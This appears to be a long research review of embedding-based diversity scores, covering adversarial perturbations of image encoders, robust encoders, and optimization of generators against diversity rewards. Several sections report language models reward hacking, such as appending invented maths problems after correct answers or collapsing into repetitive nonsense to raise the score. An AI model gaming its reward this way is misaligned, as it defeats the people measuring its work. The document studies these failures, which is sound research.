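*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers one explanation of these perturbations. It argues that images contain patterns that help predict what a picture shows but that people do not notice or use. These non-robust features change easily, so a faint perturbation can replace the pattern typical of dogs with the one typical of boats. On this account, an encoder that responds strongly to the perturbation is using regularities in its training data, and a diversity score would be counting real differences that no viewer values.

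The rival explanation is that the model is flawed. Mopuri and colleagues note that earlier researchers had suggested networks behave too much like weighted sums or learn from too few examples. A perturbation would then exploit a response that does not correspond to anything useful in the images.

The two accounts differ on whether a perturbation made for one encoder should transfer, meaning that it also affects another. If the patterns are useful, encoders trained on similar images should learn many of the same ones, so perturbations should transfer. If the cause is an accident of one network's training, perturbations should mostly fail on other encoders. Transfer isn't conclusive evidence that the patterns are useful, because networks of similar design can also share a fault.

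Evidence from older classifiers favours the explanation that networks share features or faults. Perturbations that Mopuri and colleagues made for a network called VGG-F changed its label for 94% of photographs. The same perturbations changed CaffeNet's label for 81%, GoogLeNet's for 64% and ResNet-152's for 48%. All four networks had learned the same task from the same data.

Pulfer and colleagues, however, tested 18 modern encoders and found that perturbations rarely transferred between them. Transfer followed no clear pattern, although it was more likely between encoders of different sizes from the same family. They also made perturbations for DINOv2 and tested them on a version whose weights had all been trained further. Accuracy was 0.2% with the original encoder and 92.4% with the further-trained one. This difference is hard to explain if the perturbations consisted mainly of patterns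 that any good encoder would use.

But perturbations may transfer poorly partly because the attacks are weak. Pulfer and colleagues made stronger perturbations for the encoder iBOT, changing brightness by an average of about 2.5% of its range, and tested them on DINOv2. DINOv2's classification accuracy was still 85.5% with the usual method but fell to 39.2% with a method designed for transfer. Mopuri and colleagues' limit of 10 steps also allowed larger changes than the 1% average in the main tests of modern encoders.

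Both explanations are probably partly true, and someone checking a score doesn't need to choose between them. A second encoder will often expose perturbations made for the first, but it gives much less protection if the attacker included both in the objective. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator of perturbations against seven classifiers at once, and it changed the labels the classifiers gave to about 80% of photographs on average.

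### Robust encoders

The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the most harmful perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the encoder to resist it. Croce and colleagues used a version called FARE:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here φ_orig is the original encoder and φ the new one. The inner step finds the perturbation that moves the new embedding furthest from the original embedding of the clean picture, and the outer step reduces that distance. FARE needs no labels, whereas an alternative, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet pictures with their class names. For both methods, two passes through ImageNet with ε = 4/255 were enough.

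The table shows agreement with human judgements of similarity. In NIGHTS, people compared pictures that differ in features such as pose or number of objects, and in BAPPS they compared slightly damaged versions of small image patches.

| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
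| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

The robust encoders match people's similarity judgments more often even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that don't carry meaning and makes the encoders rely more on shape than texture, as people do. But the encoders also became less accurate at classifying clean pictures. This fits well with the idea that training suppresses features, since patterns that people can't see may help with classifying a picture but not with judging similarity as people do.

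The attacked BAPPS results are the most relevant ones for near-copies. They range from 19% to 27%, which is far above zero but still worse than guessing. A robust encoder therefore makes inflation harder but does not make small differences trustworthy. The score that a set of attacked copies would get with one of these encoders is unknown.

Training with TeCoA gave better results on the similarity tests, but training with FARE kept the encoder closer to the original on other tasks. In the filter for sexual images, CLIP recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures, the FARE version 92.2% and the TeCoA version 79.0%. Under attack with ε = 8/255, they recognised 4.2%, 75.0% and 70.4% respectively. For diversity scores on pictures unlike ImageNet's, FARE looks like the safer choice.

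Alfarra and colleagues applied the same idea to FID in 2022. Their R-FID replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. On ImageNet, changes of up to 0.01 gave an R-FID of only 4.5 with the more robust of two versions, compared with an ordinary FID of 7,929. The two numbers come from different encoders, so their ratio means little, and comparisons within R-FID are more informative. The weakest visible random noise tested gave 16.7, so R-FID rightly rated the faint perturbation as the smaller change. But perturbations of up to 0.03 gave 264.6, more than the 198.3 for the heaviest random noise, so R-FID again rated a faint change as worse than an obvious one.

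Some methods provide mathematical guarantees instead of test results. *LipSim* ensures that an embedding moves no farther than the length of the change in the picture. It reports guaranteed performance for lengths up to 108/255, or 0.42. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, so those guarantees don't cover the attacks in the table. *LipSim* also agreed with people less often on clean NIGHTS pictures, at 85% to 89%.

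Retraining an encoder isn't always possible. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of an encoder inside a larger model, where everything that depends on the encoder would have to be retrained too. For such cases, its method processes the input picture instead, while *Robustness Tokens* adds ten trained tokens to the model. *Beyond Classification* tested adding noise to the picture and then removing it with a diffusion model, and found that strong noise harmed performance on every task. People who use diversity scores can usually change the encoder more easily, but their scores are then no longer comparable with published scores from the standard encoder. A robust encoder can also still give too much weight to visible backgrounds, even though it resists faint patterns.

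### Why text is different

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel by 1%. Language models and text encoders process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing in between. The gradient can show that moving one token's vector slightly in some direction would change the sentence's embedding, but the moved vector usually corresponds to no token. Pixel values are also discrete, but their steps are so small that rounding does little harm. Pulfer and colleagues saved their perturbed pictures as ordinary image files and reloaded them before testing.

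An attacker who wants to change a text's embedding therefore has to search among replacements of whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token sentence, and gradients can help decide which to try. Most replacements visibly change the meaning or spoil the sentence, so a reader would notice if they were used to give ten copies of a text different embeddings.

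The closest thing to an invisible perturbation is changing characters without changing how the text looks. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" in most fonts, and a zero-width space isn't displayed, but either can change how the tokenizer splits the text. How much this changes the embedding depends on the encoder and on any cleaning done first. Converting look-alike characters to a standard form and deleting invisible ones undoes these particular changes and takes almost no computation.

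## What happens when a generator is optimized for the score

A flaw in a diversity score that affects one output in a thousand hardly matters when the score is only used for measurement, but searching for high scores can make the flawed output the usual result. Suppose a language model writes sets of ten stories, and one set in a thousand is gibberish that scores higher than any set of real stories. Someone who scores a single set has a 0.1% chance of getting the gibberish, but someone who generates many sets and keeps the highest-scoring one is much more likely to get it.

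| Sets generated | Chance that the highest-scoring set is gibberish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The score has the same formula and the same rate of errors in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

Selection can only return sets that the generator would have produced anyway. In steering, an optimizer adjusts the generator's inputs or choices as it runs to raise the score, and can reach outputs that would almost never come up by chance. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, training it to make outputs that earn high rewards more likely.

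Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original generator. The generator with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each output y the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where π_ref is the original generator's probability and R is the reward. If the gibberish earns 7β more reward than everything else, its odds rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. An output that the original generator produced once in a thousand times would then appear about half the time.

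More searching isn't always harmful. If the highest-scoring sets are also the ones that readers find most varied, stronger optimization produces more real variety.

### Steering an image generator

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, turn random noise into a picture. With the same prompt, different noise often produces nearly the same picture. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *It's Never Too Late* by optimizing the noise while leaving the generator and the prompt unchanged.

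They generated four pictures from four samples of noise, then used the gradient of a combined objective to adjust the noise. One part was a log-determinant computed from DINOv2 embeddings, which rewards differences between the pictures. Another was the score from HPSv2, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. A third kept the overall strength of the noise close to what the generator normally receives.

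They compared this with ordinary random noise and with an earlier method that selects four pictures from 64 candidates. There are 635,376 possible selections, so the earlier method is already a considerable search. The results below are for the generator SDXL-Turbo, averaged over 553 prompts.

| Method | Vendi score with DINOv2 | DreamSim distance | Vendi score estimated from DreamSim | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
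| Random noise | 2.00 | 0.262 | 2.04 | 0.284 |
| Four selected from 64 | 2.77 | 0.336 | 2.32 | 0.273 |
| Optimized noise | 4.00 | 0.457 | 2.77 | 0.292 |

The optimized sets have a Vendi score of 4.00, the highest possible for four pictures. But the log-determinant and this Vendi score are computed from the same similarity matrix, and both are highest when all the embeddings are at right angles. The score therefore shows that the optimization worked but gives little information about the pictures.

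DreamSim is better evidence because it was not part of the objective. The fourth column of the table gives a Vendi score estimated from the average DreamSim distance, assuming that every pair of pictures is equally far apart. By this estimate, optimization did increase variety, but by only 0.73 effective pictures, compared with 2.00 according to the optimized DINOv2 score.

With SDXL-Turbo, selection and optimization each kept a little over a third of their gains when DreamSim replaced DINOv2, so stronger optimization did not make the two measures diverge further in proportion. With Flux.1 [schnell], a larger generator, the same estimate is about 87% for selection and 71% for optimization. Optimization was expected to keep a smaller share, but the two methods also differed in their objectives and settings.

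The version of DreamSim used here is built on DINO, a relative of DINOv2, so the two may share errors. LPIPS, which uses a different network, also rose, from 0.642 to 0.767, in a run that optimized DINOv2 distances and a measure of how well the pictures matched the prompt. Harrington and colleagues report a user study in which people's judgments of diversity agreed with the scores.

In another comparison, users preferred sets optimized for the log-determinant or the Vendi score to sets optimized for average pairwise distance. One odd picture can raise the average distance by itself. For example, if three pictures are identical and a fourth has a similarity of 0 to them, the average distance is 0.5, half the value for four unrelated pictures, but the Vendi score is only 1.75 out of a possible 4.

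Image quality also seems to have stayed about the same. HPSv2 rose slightly, but this is weak evidence because HPSv2 was part of the objective. PickScore, a similar measure not used in the optimization, fell only from 0.217 to 0.215 when Flux.1 [schnell] generated images from long, detailed prompts.

These results look surprisingly good given how easily faint patterns can move DINOv2 embeddings. A likely reason is that the optimizer could change only the noise, not the pixels themselves, and the generator then turned that noise into an ordinary-looking picture. The largest changes were in the lowest frequencies of the noise, meaning its broad layout, and the pictures differed visibly in colour, pose and background.

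The Vendi score of 4.00 had a standard deviation of 0.000 across prompts. Four pictures made from one prompt should have something in common, yet their embeddings were at right angles almost every time. Some of that score may come from details that viewers would not notice. Rescoring the pictures with an encoder trained to resist faint perturbations would help test this.

### Rewarding a language model for different responses

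Training a language model to write highly rated responses often makes those responses more alike. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DQO, a method designed to prevent this by rewarding both quality and diversity.

For each prompt, the model writes a group of k responses, usually four. An encoder, MiniLM by default, embeds each one, and the cosine similarities of the embeddings form a matrix L. Identical embeddings would send the log-determinant of L to minus infinity and destabilize training, so DQO adds the identity matrix I before taking the determinant. Response i then earns

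$$r(x,y_i)+\alpha\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where r is the quality reward for response yᵢ to prompt x, L₋ᵢ is the matrix without that response, and α is the weight of diversity. The logarithm measures how much the response adds to the volume spanned by the others.

With four responses, this logarithm is 0.22 if the embeddings are identical and 0.69 if they are at right angles to each other. At α = 1, a completely different response therefore earns at most 0.47 more than a copy. The quality rewards are divided by roughly the highest value observed, so an excellent response earns about 1. These settings reward the model for varying its responses, but usually not enough to offset a large loss in quality.

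#### Two formulas and one travel question

A small experiment shows how much the diversity formula matters. Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then sampled 100 recommendations from each.

| Training reward | Cities recommended | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
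| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

With pairwise distance, the model named four cities, and two of them received 85 of the 100 recommendations. With the determinant, it named eleven, but three of them received 86. The last column applies the ecologists' formula to the counts, treating each city as a species. By this measure the determinant's advantage is about 50%, which is a fairer summary than the number of cities named.

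Average distance can be higher when a model repeats an answer than when it gives a new one. Suppose two responses recommend different cities and have a similarity of 0.4. The model's third response could repeat one of those cities or name a new one that has a similarity of 0.75 to both. The average distance is 0.40 with the repetition and 0.37 with the new city, so the repetition scores higher. DQO would score the new city higher, because the determinant of L + I is 5.88 with the new city and 5.68 with the repetition.

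This case is encouraging because anyone can check the variety by counting cities, without an encoder. But it covers only one prompt, with one set of results per method, so repeating the training might give somewhat different numbers.

#### Results on ordinary tasks

On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, DQO made responses more varied in ways that helped when the model had several attempts. A model trained for quality alone solved 76.8% of problems with one attempt and 87.9% within ten, while a model trained with DQO solved 76.3% and 91.2%. The share of distinct four-word sequences in ten responses rose from 0.32 to 0.42.

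More varied wording alone does not guarantee that a model will solve more problems. GRPO-likelihood, a rival method in the same comparison, raised the share of distinct sequences to 0.86 but solved only 80.4% of problems within ten attempts. The success rate within ten attempts is a good check on a diversity reward because unhelpful variety does not raise it.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to compare responses from DQO and from ordinary training on 18 prompts. On a scale where 0.5 means equally diverse and 1 strongly favours DQO, the average was 0.66, and DQO scored at least 0.5 on every prompt. GPT-4o-mini gave a similar average of 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as highly correlated, but the scores they list have a correlation of only about 0.4. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people about which method was more diverse overall, but was much less reliable on individual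 prompts.

Changing the encoder made little difference. On GSM8K, success rates within ten attempts ranged from 90.4% to 91.2% across three encoders. On Dolly, a set of varied instructions, quality stayed between 5.75 and 5.92 on the reward model's scale. DQO's results evidently don't depend on a peculiarity of MiniLM. But all these encoders represent general meaning, so they could all give high scores to the same worthless differences.

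### Correct answers followed by unrelated problems

The GSM8K results above come from training with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and rates the whole response. Maths training more often uses an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer. When Chen and colleagues combined an outcome reward with the diversity reward, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text.

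In one example, the model was asked how many coins Gretchen has. It correctly answered 110, then continued with a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve that too.

The extra text didn't reduce the model's reward for correctness, because the checker had already found a correct answer. It raised the diversity reward because different unrelated problems have different embeddings. Suppose four correct solutions have similarities of 0.95, so that each earns a diversity bonus of 0.27. If unrelated additions made up half of each embedding, the similarities would fall to about 0.48 and the bonus would rise to 0.57, even though the solutions themselves would be as alike as before.

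To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that text unrelated to the prompt would score lower. The model then began adding problems that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to, it correctly answered 5 and then invented a problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog. The new problem shares a name and style with the original but does not help solve it.

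The failure did not occur with the reward model, which scores the whole response and can penalize irrelevant additions. However, a reward model can have weaknesses of its own, while an outcome reward is simple and hard to earn with a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues list DQO's dependence on a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks rely on outcome rewards.

These additions are worthless but, unlike a faint pattern in a photograph, easy to see. Anyone reading the Gretchen response would notice the question about powers of 5. The encoder made no obvious mistake, because a text about coins and powers of 5 does differ in meaning from a text about coins alone. A held-out encoder would probably also give the padded responses a high diversity score.

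#### The same temptation without an encoder

Diversity rewards that don't use embeddings can also encourage padding. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded solutions to maths problems for using different wording and formulas from other solutions to the same problem. Responses became far longer when all of them, or only the incorrect ones, could earn this reward. Their method, DIVER, therefore gives it only to correct responses.

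The formula reward is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response, so adding formulas can make a longer response score higher. A solution with four formulas that all appear in other responses scores 0. If the model adds twelve irrelevant formulas that appear in no other response, the score rises to 12/16, or 0.75.

Restricting the reward to correct responses removes the incentive to write long wrong ones. It would not have stopped the model from adding a question about powers of 5, because the answer about Gretchen's coins was correct.

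Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their reward leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged. They base the reward on changes in diversity as the response grows, and these changes add up to the diversity of the finished response. So of two correct responses, the more unusual one still earns more, whatever makes it unusual. Guarantees of this type normally require the added quantity to be zero at the end of the response, so the theorem offers little protection against padding.

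The reward can still be useful. DIVER scored 3.2 points higher than ordinary training on benchmarks outside mathematics. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the share it solved within 32 attempts also rose by 6.7 points.

In *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward changes of approach and candidate answers within a response, but only up to a maximum number. They report that models did not raise this reward by repeating the markers for a change of approach. The cap removes any reward for padding beyond the maximum, though a model could still reach it with poor attempts.

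### How quality falls as the diversity reward grows

Two settings control how strongly DQO rewards diversity. One is the weight α. The other is γ, the multiple of the identity matrix that DQO adds to L, which makes the determinant det(L + γI). A small γ brings the reward closer to the plain log-determinant, which severely penalizes near-copies.

The two settings can be combined into one number, the largest bonus a completely different response can get over a copy in a group of four. The table lists this bonus, calculated from the formula, next to results that Chen and colleagues report for Dolly.

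| α | γ | Largest bonus for being different | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 6.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Quality changes little while the diversity bonus stays below about 1, the approximate reward for an excellent response. At 2.12, the reward for being different is more than twice the reward for being good. Almost every four-word sequence is then distinct, and quality falls from 6.56 at the default setting to 3.44.

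Small differences in the last column mean little, because the paper gives the default setting a different quality score, 5.92, in other comparisons. The fall to 3.44 is far larger than that discrepancy. The quality score also comes from the reward model used in training, so it fell even though the generator was still being rewarded for raising it.

The same change did less harm on GSM8K. With α = 1, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 lowered success with one attempt from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised success within ten attempts from 91.2% to 93.9%. Someone who can check ten answers might accept that tradeoff. With α = 2, the same reduction lowered success with one attempt from 76.7% to 63.5% and success within ten attempts from 92.7% to 91.3%.

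How strongly to optimize a generator for diversity depends on the task. A user can look for the point where an independent measure of usefulness stops improving, but can't find it from the diversity score, which keeps rising past that point.

### Conversations that turned into nonsense

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models talk to each other for hundreds of rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words but stayed close to the same subjects. The researchers tried thirteen ways to widen the conversations, including reinforcement learning with a diversity reward.

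That experiment used Qwen-7B, a fairly small model, and updated it during the conversation. At each step the model wrote six candidate replies. A candidate received a higher reward if it differed from the previous two rounds, from the other speakers' current replies, and from the first three rounds. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original model, and the reward included no separate measure of quality.

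They ran three conversations of 200 rounds and measured diversity in stretches of ten rounds with text-embedding-3-large embeddings. The diversity scores were higher than in conversations without the training.

| Measure | Increase in cosine distance | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first ten rounds | 0.403 | 0.00004 |
| Distance from the second ten rounds | 0.094 | 0.338 |
| Distance between separate conversations | 0.259 | 0.0003 |

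The second result suggests that most of the change happened early, although the first looks like a great success. If a conversation jumps to a new place and stays there, every later stretch is far from the beginning even though the conversation has stopped moving. Measuring from the second stretch leaves out that jump.

The transcripts explain the third result. All three conversations had turned into different kinds of nonsense. One endlessly repeated "next" and the Chinese for "next step", mixed with scraps of program code. Another kept returning to fragments about mathematical transformations. The conversations were far apart because each had got stuck on its own set of words. Their vocabulary soon levelled off, whereas in ordinary conversations it kept growing.

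This was the only one of the thirteen methods that significantly increased the distance between conversations. Kong and colleagues read the transcripts and rightly decided not to count it as a success. As with the added maths problems, the change was worthless, and it was plain to see in the text. Someone looking only at the distances would have picked the worst conversations as the most diverse.

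Nonsense does not automatically score high. In another of their experiments, raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, from 0 to 2 expanded the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 about 36-fold but reduced the distance between its conversations from 0.45 to 0.02. Long stretches of nearly random words probably average out to similar embeddings. The trained model had instead produced repetitive nonsense that differed from one conversation to the next, and the encoder placed those conversations far apart. An evaluator who tests a score only on random gibberish could therefore wrongly conclude that a trained model cannot raise it with nonsense.

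Steering word choice gave a different result. At each step, history-conditioned avoidance decoding penalized words that would make a reply resemble recent ones. It measured resemblance partly with the model's internal representations and partly with MiniLM embeddings. Kong and colleagues evaluated the outcome with text-embedding-3-large, which the method had not used. By that measure, conversations moved less from their starting point (0.110 compared with 0.144) and were closer to each other (0.108 compared with 0.214).

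The avoidance method always took the highest-scoring word instead of sampling, which alone may have made separate conversations more alike. It is also unclear how much the replies differed according to MiniLM. But an evaluator who used MiniLM for both steering and measurement could have missed the drop in diversity measured with another encoder.

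## Whether variety can be defined without choosing features

When a language model added a puzzle about powers of 5 to its answer about Gretchen's coins, the two parts differed in meaning, but nobody wanted that difference. A score could ignore such differences if somebody chose which differences matter. A formula that worked this out from the items alone would be more convenient, and the simplest one would count everything that two items have in common. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe showed that this count is the same for every pair.

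### The ugly duckling theorem

Suppose one photograph shows a spaniel on a sofa, a second shows a spaniel on a beach and a third shows a poodle on a beach. Most people would probably call the first and third the least alike. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of each photograph. If predicates that are true of the same photographs count as one, there are exactly eight predicates.

| Predicate | Spaniel, sofa | Spaniel, beach | Poodle, beach |
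|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a dog | yes | yes | yes |
| Shows a spaniel | yes | yes | no |
| Shows a beach | no | yes | yes |
| Shows a poodle or a sofa | yes | no | yes |
| Shows a sofa | yes | no | no |
| Shows a spaniel on a beach | no | yes | no |
| Shows a poodle | no | no | yes |
| Shows a cat | no | no | no |

Each pair of the three photographs shares exactly two predicates. One is "shows a dog", which applies to all three, and the other applies only to that pair. The first and last photographs share "shows a poodle or a sofa" just as the first two share "shows a spaniel".

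For n items there are 2ⁿ predicates. Any two items share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a shared predicate must be true of both but can be true or false of each of the other n − 2 items. With ten photographs, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

A diversity score built on this count would be useless. Any two distinguishable items also agree on exactly half of the predicates, if agreement includes predicates that are false of both. If the kernel uses that share as its measure of similarity, every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and any ten distinguishable items have a Vendi score of 5.35. Ten different animals would score the same as ten copies of one photograph that differ in a single pixel.

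The obvious objection is that "shows a poodle or a sofa" isn't a real feature. In *Diversity*, the economists Nehring and Puppe accept "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" as a natural attribute but call "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" entirely artificial. If we remove the poodle-or-sofa predicate from the table, the first and last photographs share only one predicate and the other two pairs still share two, which agrees with the ordinary judgment. But those two pairs are still tied, so removing the predicate doesn't settle whether a shared breed matters more than a shared beach.

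It also isn't obvious which predicates are artificial. Suppose a language had a single word, "blick", for anything that shows a poodle or a sofa. Among these three photographs, "spaniel" would then mean "blick or beach, but not both", and would be the word that looked contrived. Quine (1969) discussed a similar puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word that competes with "green" as a description of emeralds. He thought that two green emeralds are intuitively more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green, but that a general notion of similarity had dubious scientific standing. A diversity score can't use that notion to choose its predicates anyway, because similarity is what it has to compute.

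Another response is to deny that resemblance is a count. The book chapter *Pictures and Properties* starts from three plausible claims that conflict: a picture is realistic to the degree that it resembles its subject in relevant respects, there are as many properties as possible predicates, and resemblance is the number of shared properties divided by the total. The chapter proposes to revise the third. A diversity score can also give predicates different weights instead of counting them equally. A large weight on "shows a spaniel" makes the first two photographs the most alike, and a large weight on "shows a beach" makes it the last two. The theorem doesn't undermine a weighted score, but it does mean that logic alone can't supply the weights.

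### Goodman's argument about respects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means nothing until someone names the respect in which they are similar, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin later illustrated this with plums and lawnmowers, which have infinitely many properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kg and weighing less than 10,001 kg, and just as many differences.

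Goodman argued that counting only important respects can't support fixed distinctions, because importance changes with context and interest. But an encoder's weights stay the same whatever the user wants to know. The statement "These photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.774" is therefore less complete than it sounds, because it gives a number with a definite meaning for one encoder without specifying the respects behind it.

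*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) replies that Goodman's critique contains valuable insights but doesn't justify giving up on similarity. It relies on two theories from psychology and cognitive science. Amos Tversky treated similarity as a comparison of sets of features, and Peter Gärdenfors revived the idea of similarity as closeness in a geometric space. The reply seems right, since both theories make similarity precise enough to use, but users still have to supply the features for Tversky's theory or the dimensions of the space for Gärdenfors's.

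Tversky's experiments also raise a problem for distances between embeddings. In any ordinary space, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. People's judgments sometimes broke this rule when one object resembled two others in different respects. With the three photographs, someone might compare the two spaniels by breed and the two beach scenes by place, and find both pairs very close. The first and last photographs share neither breed nor place, so they could seem further apart than the two short distances added together. Straight-line distances between fixed embeddings can't reproduce this, because the person switches between breed and place from one comparison to the next.

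### Diversity as the total weight of features

If somebody has to choose the features, a theory of diversity might as well put the choice into the formula. Nehring and Puppe did this in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They define the diversity of a set S as

$$v(S)=\sum_{f\ \text{present in}\ S}\lambda_f$$

where λ_f is the weight of feature f, which is never negative. A feature counts once if at least one item has it, however many others have it too.

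Nehring and Puppe use whales, rhinoceroses and sharks as their example. The weights here are made up. Suppose each species has features of its own with a total weight of 1, and "mammal" and "fish" also have a weight of 1 each. Whales and rhinos together then have a diversity of 3, because "mammal" counts only once, while whales and sharks have 4. If we add "lives in the ocean" and "lives on land", with a weight of 2 each, whales and rhinos have 7 and whales and sharks have 6, so the choice of features changes which pair is more diverse.

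| Pair | Biological class only | Class and habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Whale and rhino | 3 | 7 |
| Whale and shark | 4 | 6 |
| Rhino and shark | 4 | 8 |

A whale and a shark are a more diverse pair than a whale and a rhino when compared by biological class, but a less diverse pair when habitat is included. Neither ranking is wrong, and no fact about the animals could settle which one to use.

In these terms, inflating a score means adding features that have weight in the encoder but none for the judge. Suppose the judge gives each breed of dog a weight of 1 and each background 0, while the encoder in effect gives both 0.5. Ten photographs of one spaniel on ten backgrounds score 1 with the judge's weights and 5.5 with the encoder's. Three breeds on one background score 3 with the judge's weights and 2 with the encoder's, so the encoder ranks the two sets the wrong way round. Adding faint pixel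 patterns or irrelevant maths problems inflates scores in the same way.

The translation is only approximate, because the Vendi score isn't a sum over features and depends on how common each one is. Writing down the judge's weights is also hard, because n items have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of items that could share a feature. That makes 1,023 attributes for ten photographs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

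The number of pairwise dissimilarities is much smaller, at most n(n − 1), or 9,900 for a hundred photographs. Nehring and Puppe showed that these are enough to determine the diversity of a whole set when the features form a hierarchy, like biological classes, or when each feature covers an unbroken stretch of a line, like ranges of body weight. They may not be enough when items vary independently in several ways. Nehring and Puppe prove this with sequences of zeros and ones, which the following table replaces with dogs.

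| Dog | Coat | Ears | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | hanging | light | small |
| B | short | hanging | dark | large |
| C | long | hanging | dark | small |
| D | short | pointed | dark | small |
| E | long | hanging | light | large |

Any two dogs in the group A, B, C and D, or in the group A, B, C and E, differ in exactly two of the four respects, so the two groups have the same pairwise dissimilarities. But the group with D includes both kinds of coat, ears, colour and size, or eight traits, while every dog in the group with E has hanging ears, so that group includes only seven. If similarity is the share of traits two dogs have in common, every pair within a group has a similarity of 0.5, and both groups have a Vendi score of 2.93.

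Any other formula that uses only the similarity matrix would also give a tie, because the two matrices are identical. The loss here is one trait in eight, and bad encoders are not the cause. A formula could use the embeddings instead, but someone would then have to specify which directions stand for ears.

### What the axioms rule out

Mathematicians often list properties, called axioms, that any good formula should have, instead of arguing about particular formulas. *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) proposes three axioms for measuring the diversity of sets of a fixed size. Monotonicity means that diversity rises whenever some distances between items grow and none shrink. Uniqueness means that replacing a duplicate with any item not already in the set raises diversity. Continuity means that diversity never jumps when distances change slightly.

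None of the existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked has all three properties. Average pairwise distance lacks uniqueness. For sixteen points in a square with sides of length 1, it reaches its maximum of 0.91 when four points are stacked at each corner, while sixteen points spread across the square get only 0.71. Leinster and Cobbold's measure also lacks uniqueness, and the Vendi score lacks both uniqueness and monotonicity.

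The Vendi score violates monotonicity because it can fall slightly when points move further apart. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, moving one of three points further from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. That example uses cosine similarity and an angle wider than 90 degrees, where the formula starts to count opposite embeddings as partly redundant. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Kernel Diversity* that the Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Using a bandwidth of 1, they kept two of the distances between three points at 1 and increased the third from 1.76 to 1.99. This works out to a drop in the score from 2.294 to 2.288. They also found violations around DINOv2 embeddings of real photographs.

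Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, which means that no known method computes them quickly for large sets. Ban and colleagues offer a faster one for embeddings. It places a mound of volume 1 over each embedding and measures the volume that the mounds cover together, counting any overlap once. Two embeddings at distance r score

$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

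where σ sets the width of the mounds. Identical embeddings score 1, and very distant ones approach 2.

This improves the formula, but the user still has to choose the features by choosing an encoder, and also has to choose σ. At r = σ, two items score 1.45. If σ is ten times smaller, the same two items score 1.98. Mironov and Prokhorenkova state that they take the distances as given and assume that diversity doesn't depend on anything else about the items.

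The axioms guarantee that one way of inflating embedding-based scores will work. If faint patterns move the embeddings of ten copies apart, every distance between them grows, and by monotonicity any measure that satisfies the axioms must rise. To keep invisible changes from raising the score, an evaluator must choose a distance function that they don't affect, for example one based on an encoder that gives all ten copies the same embedding.

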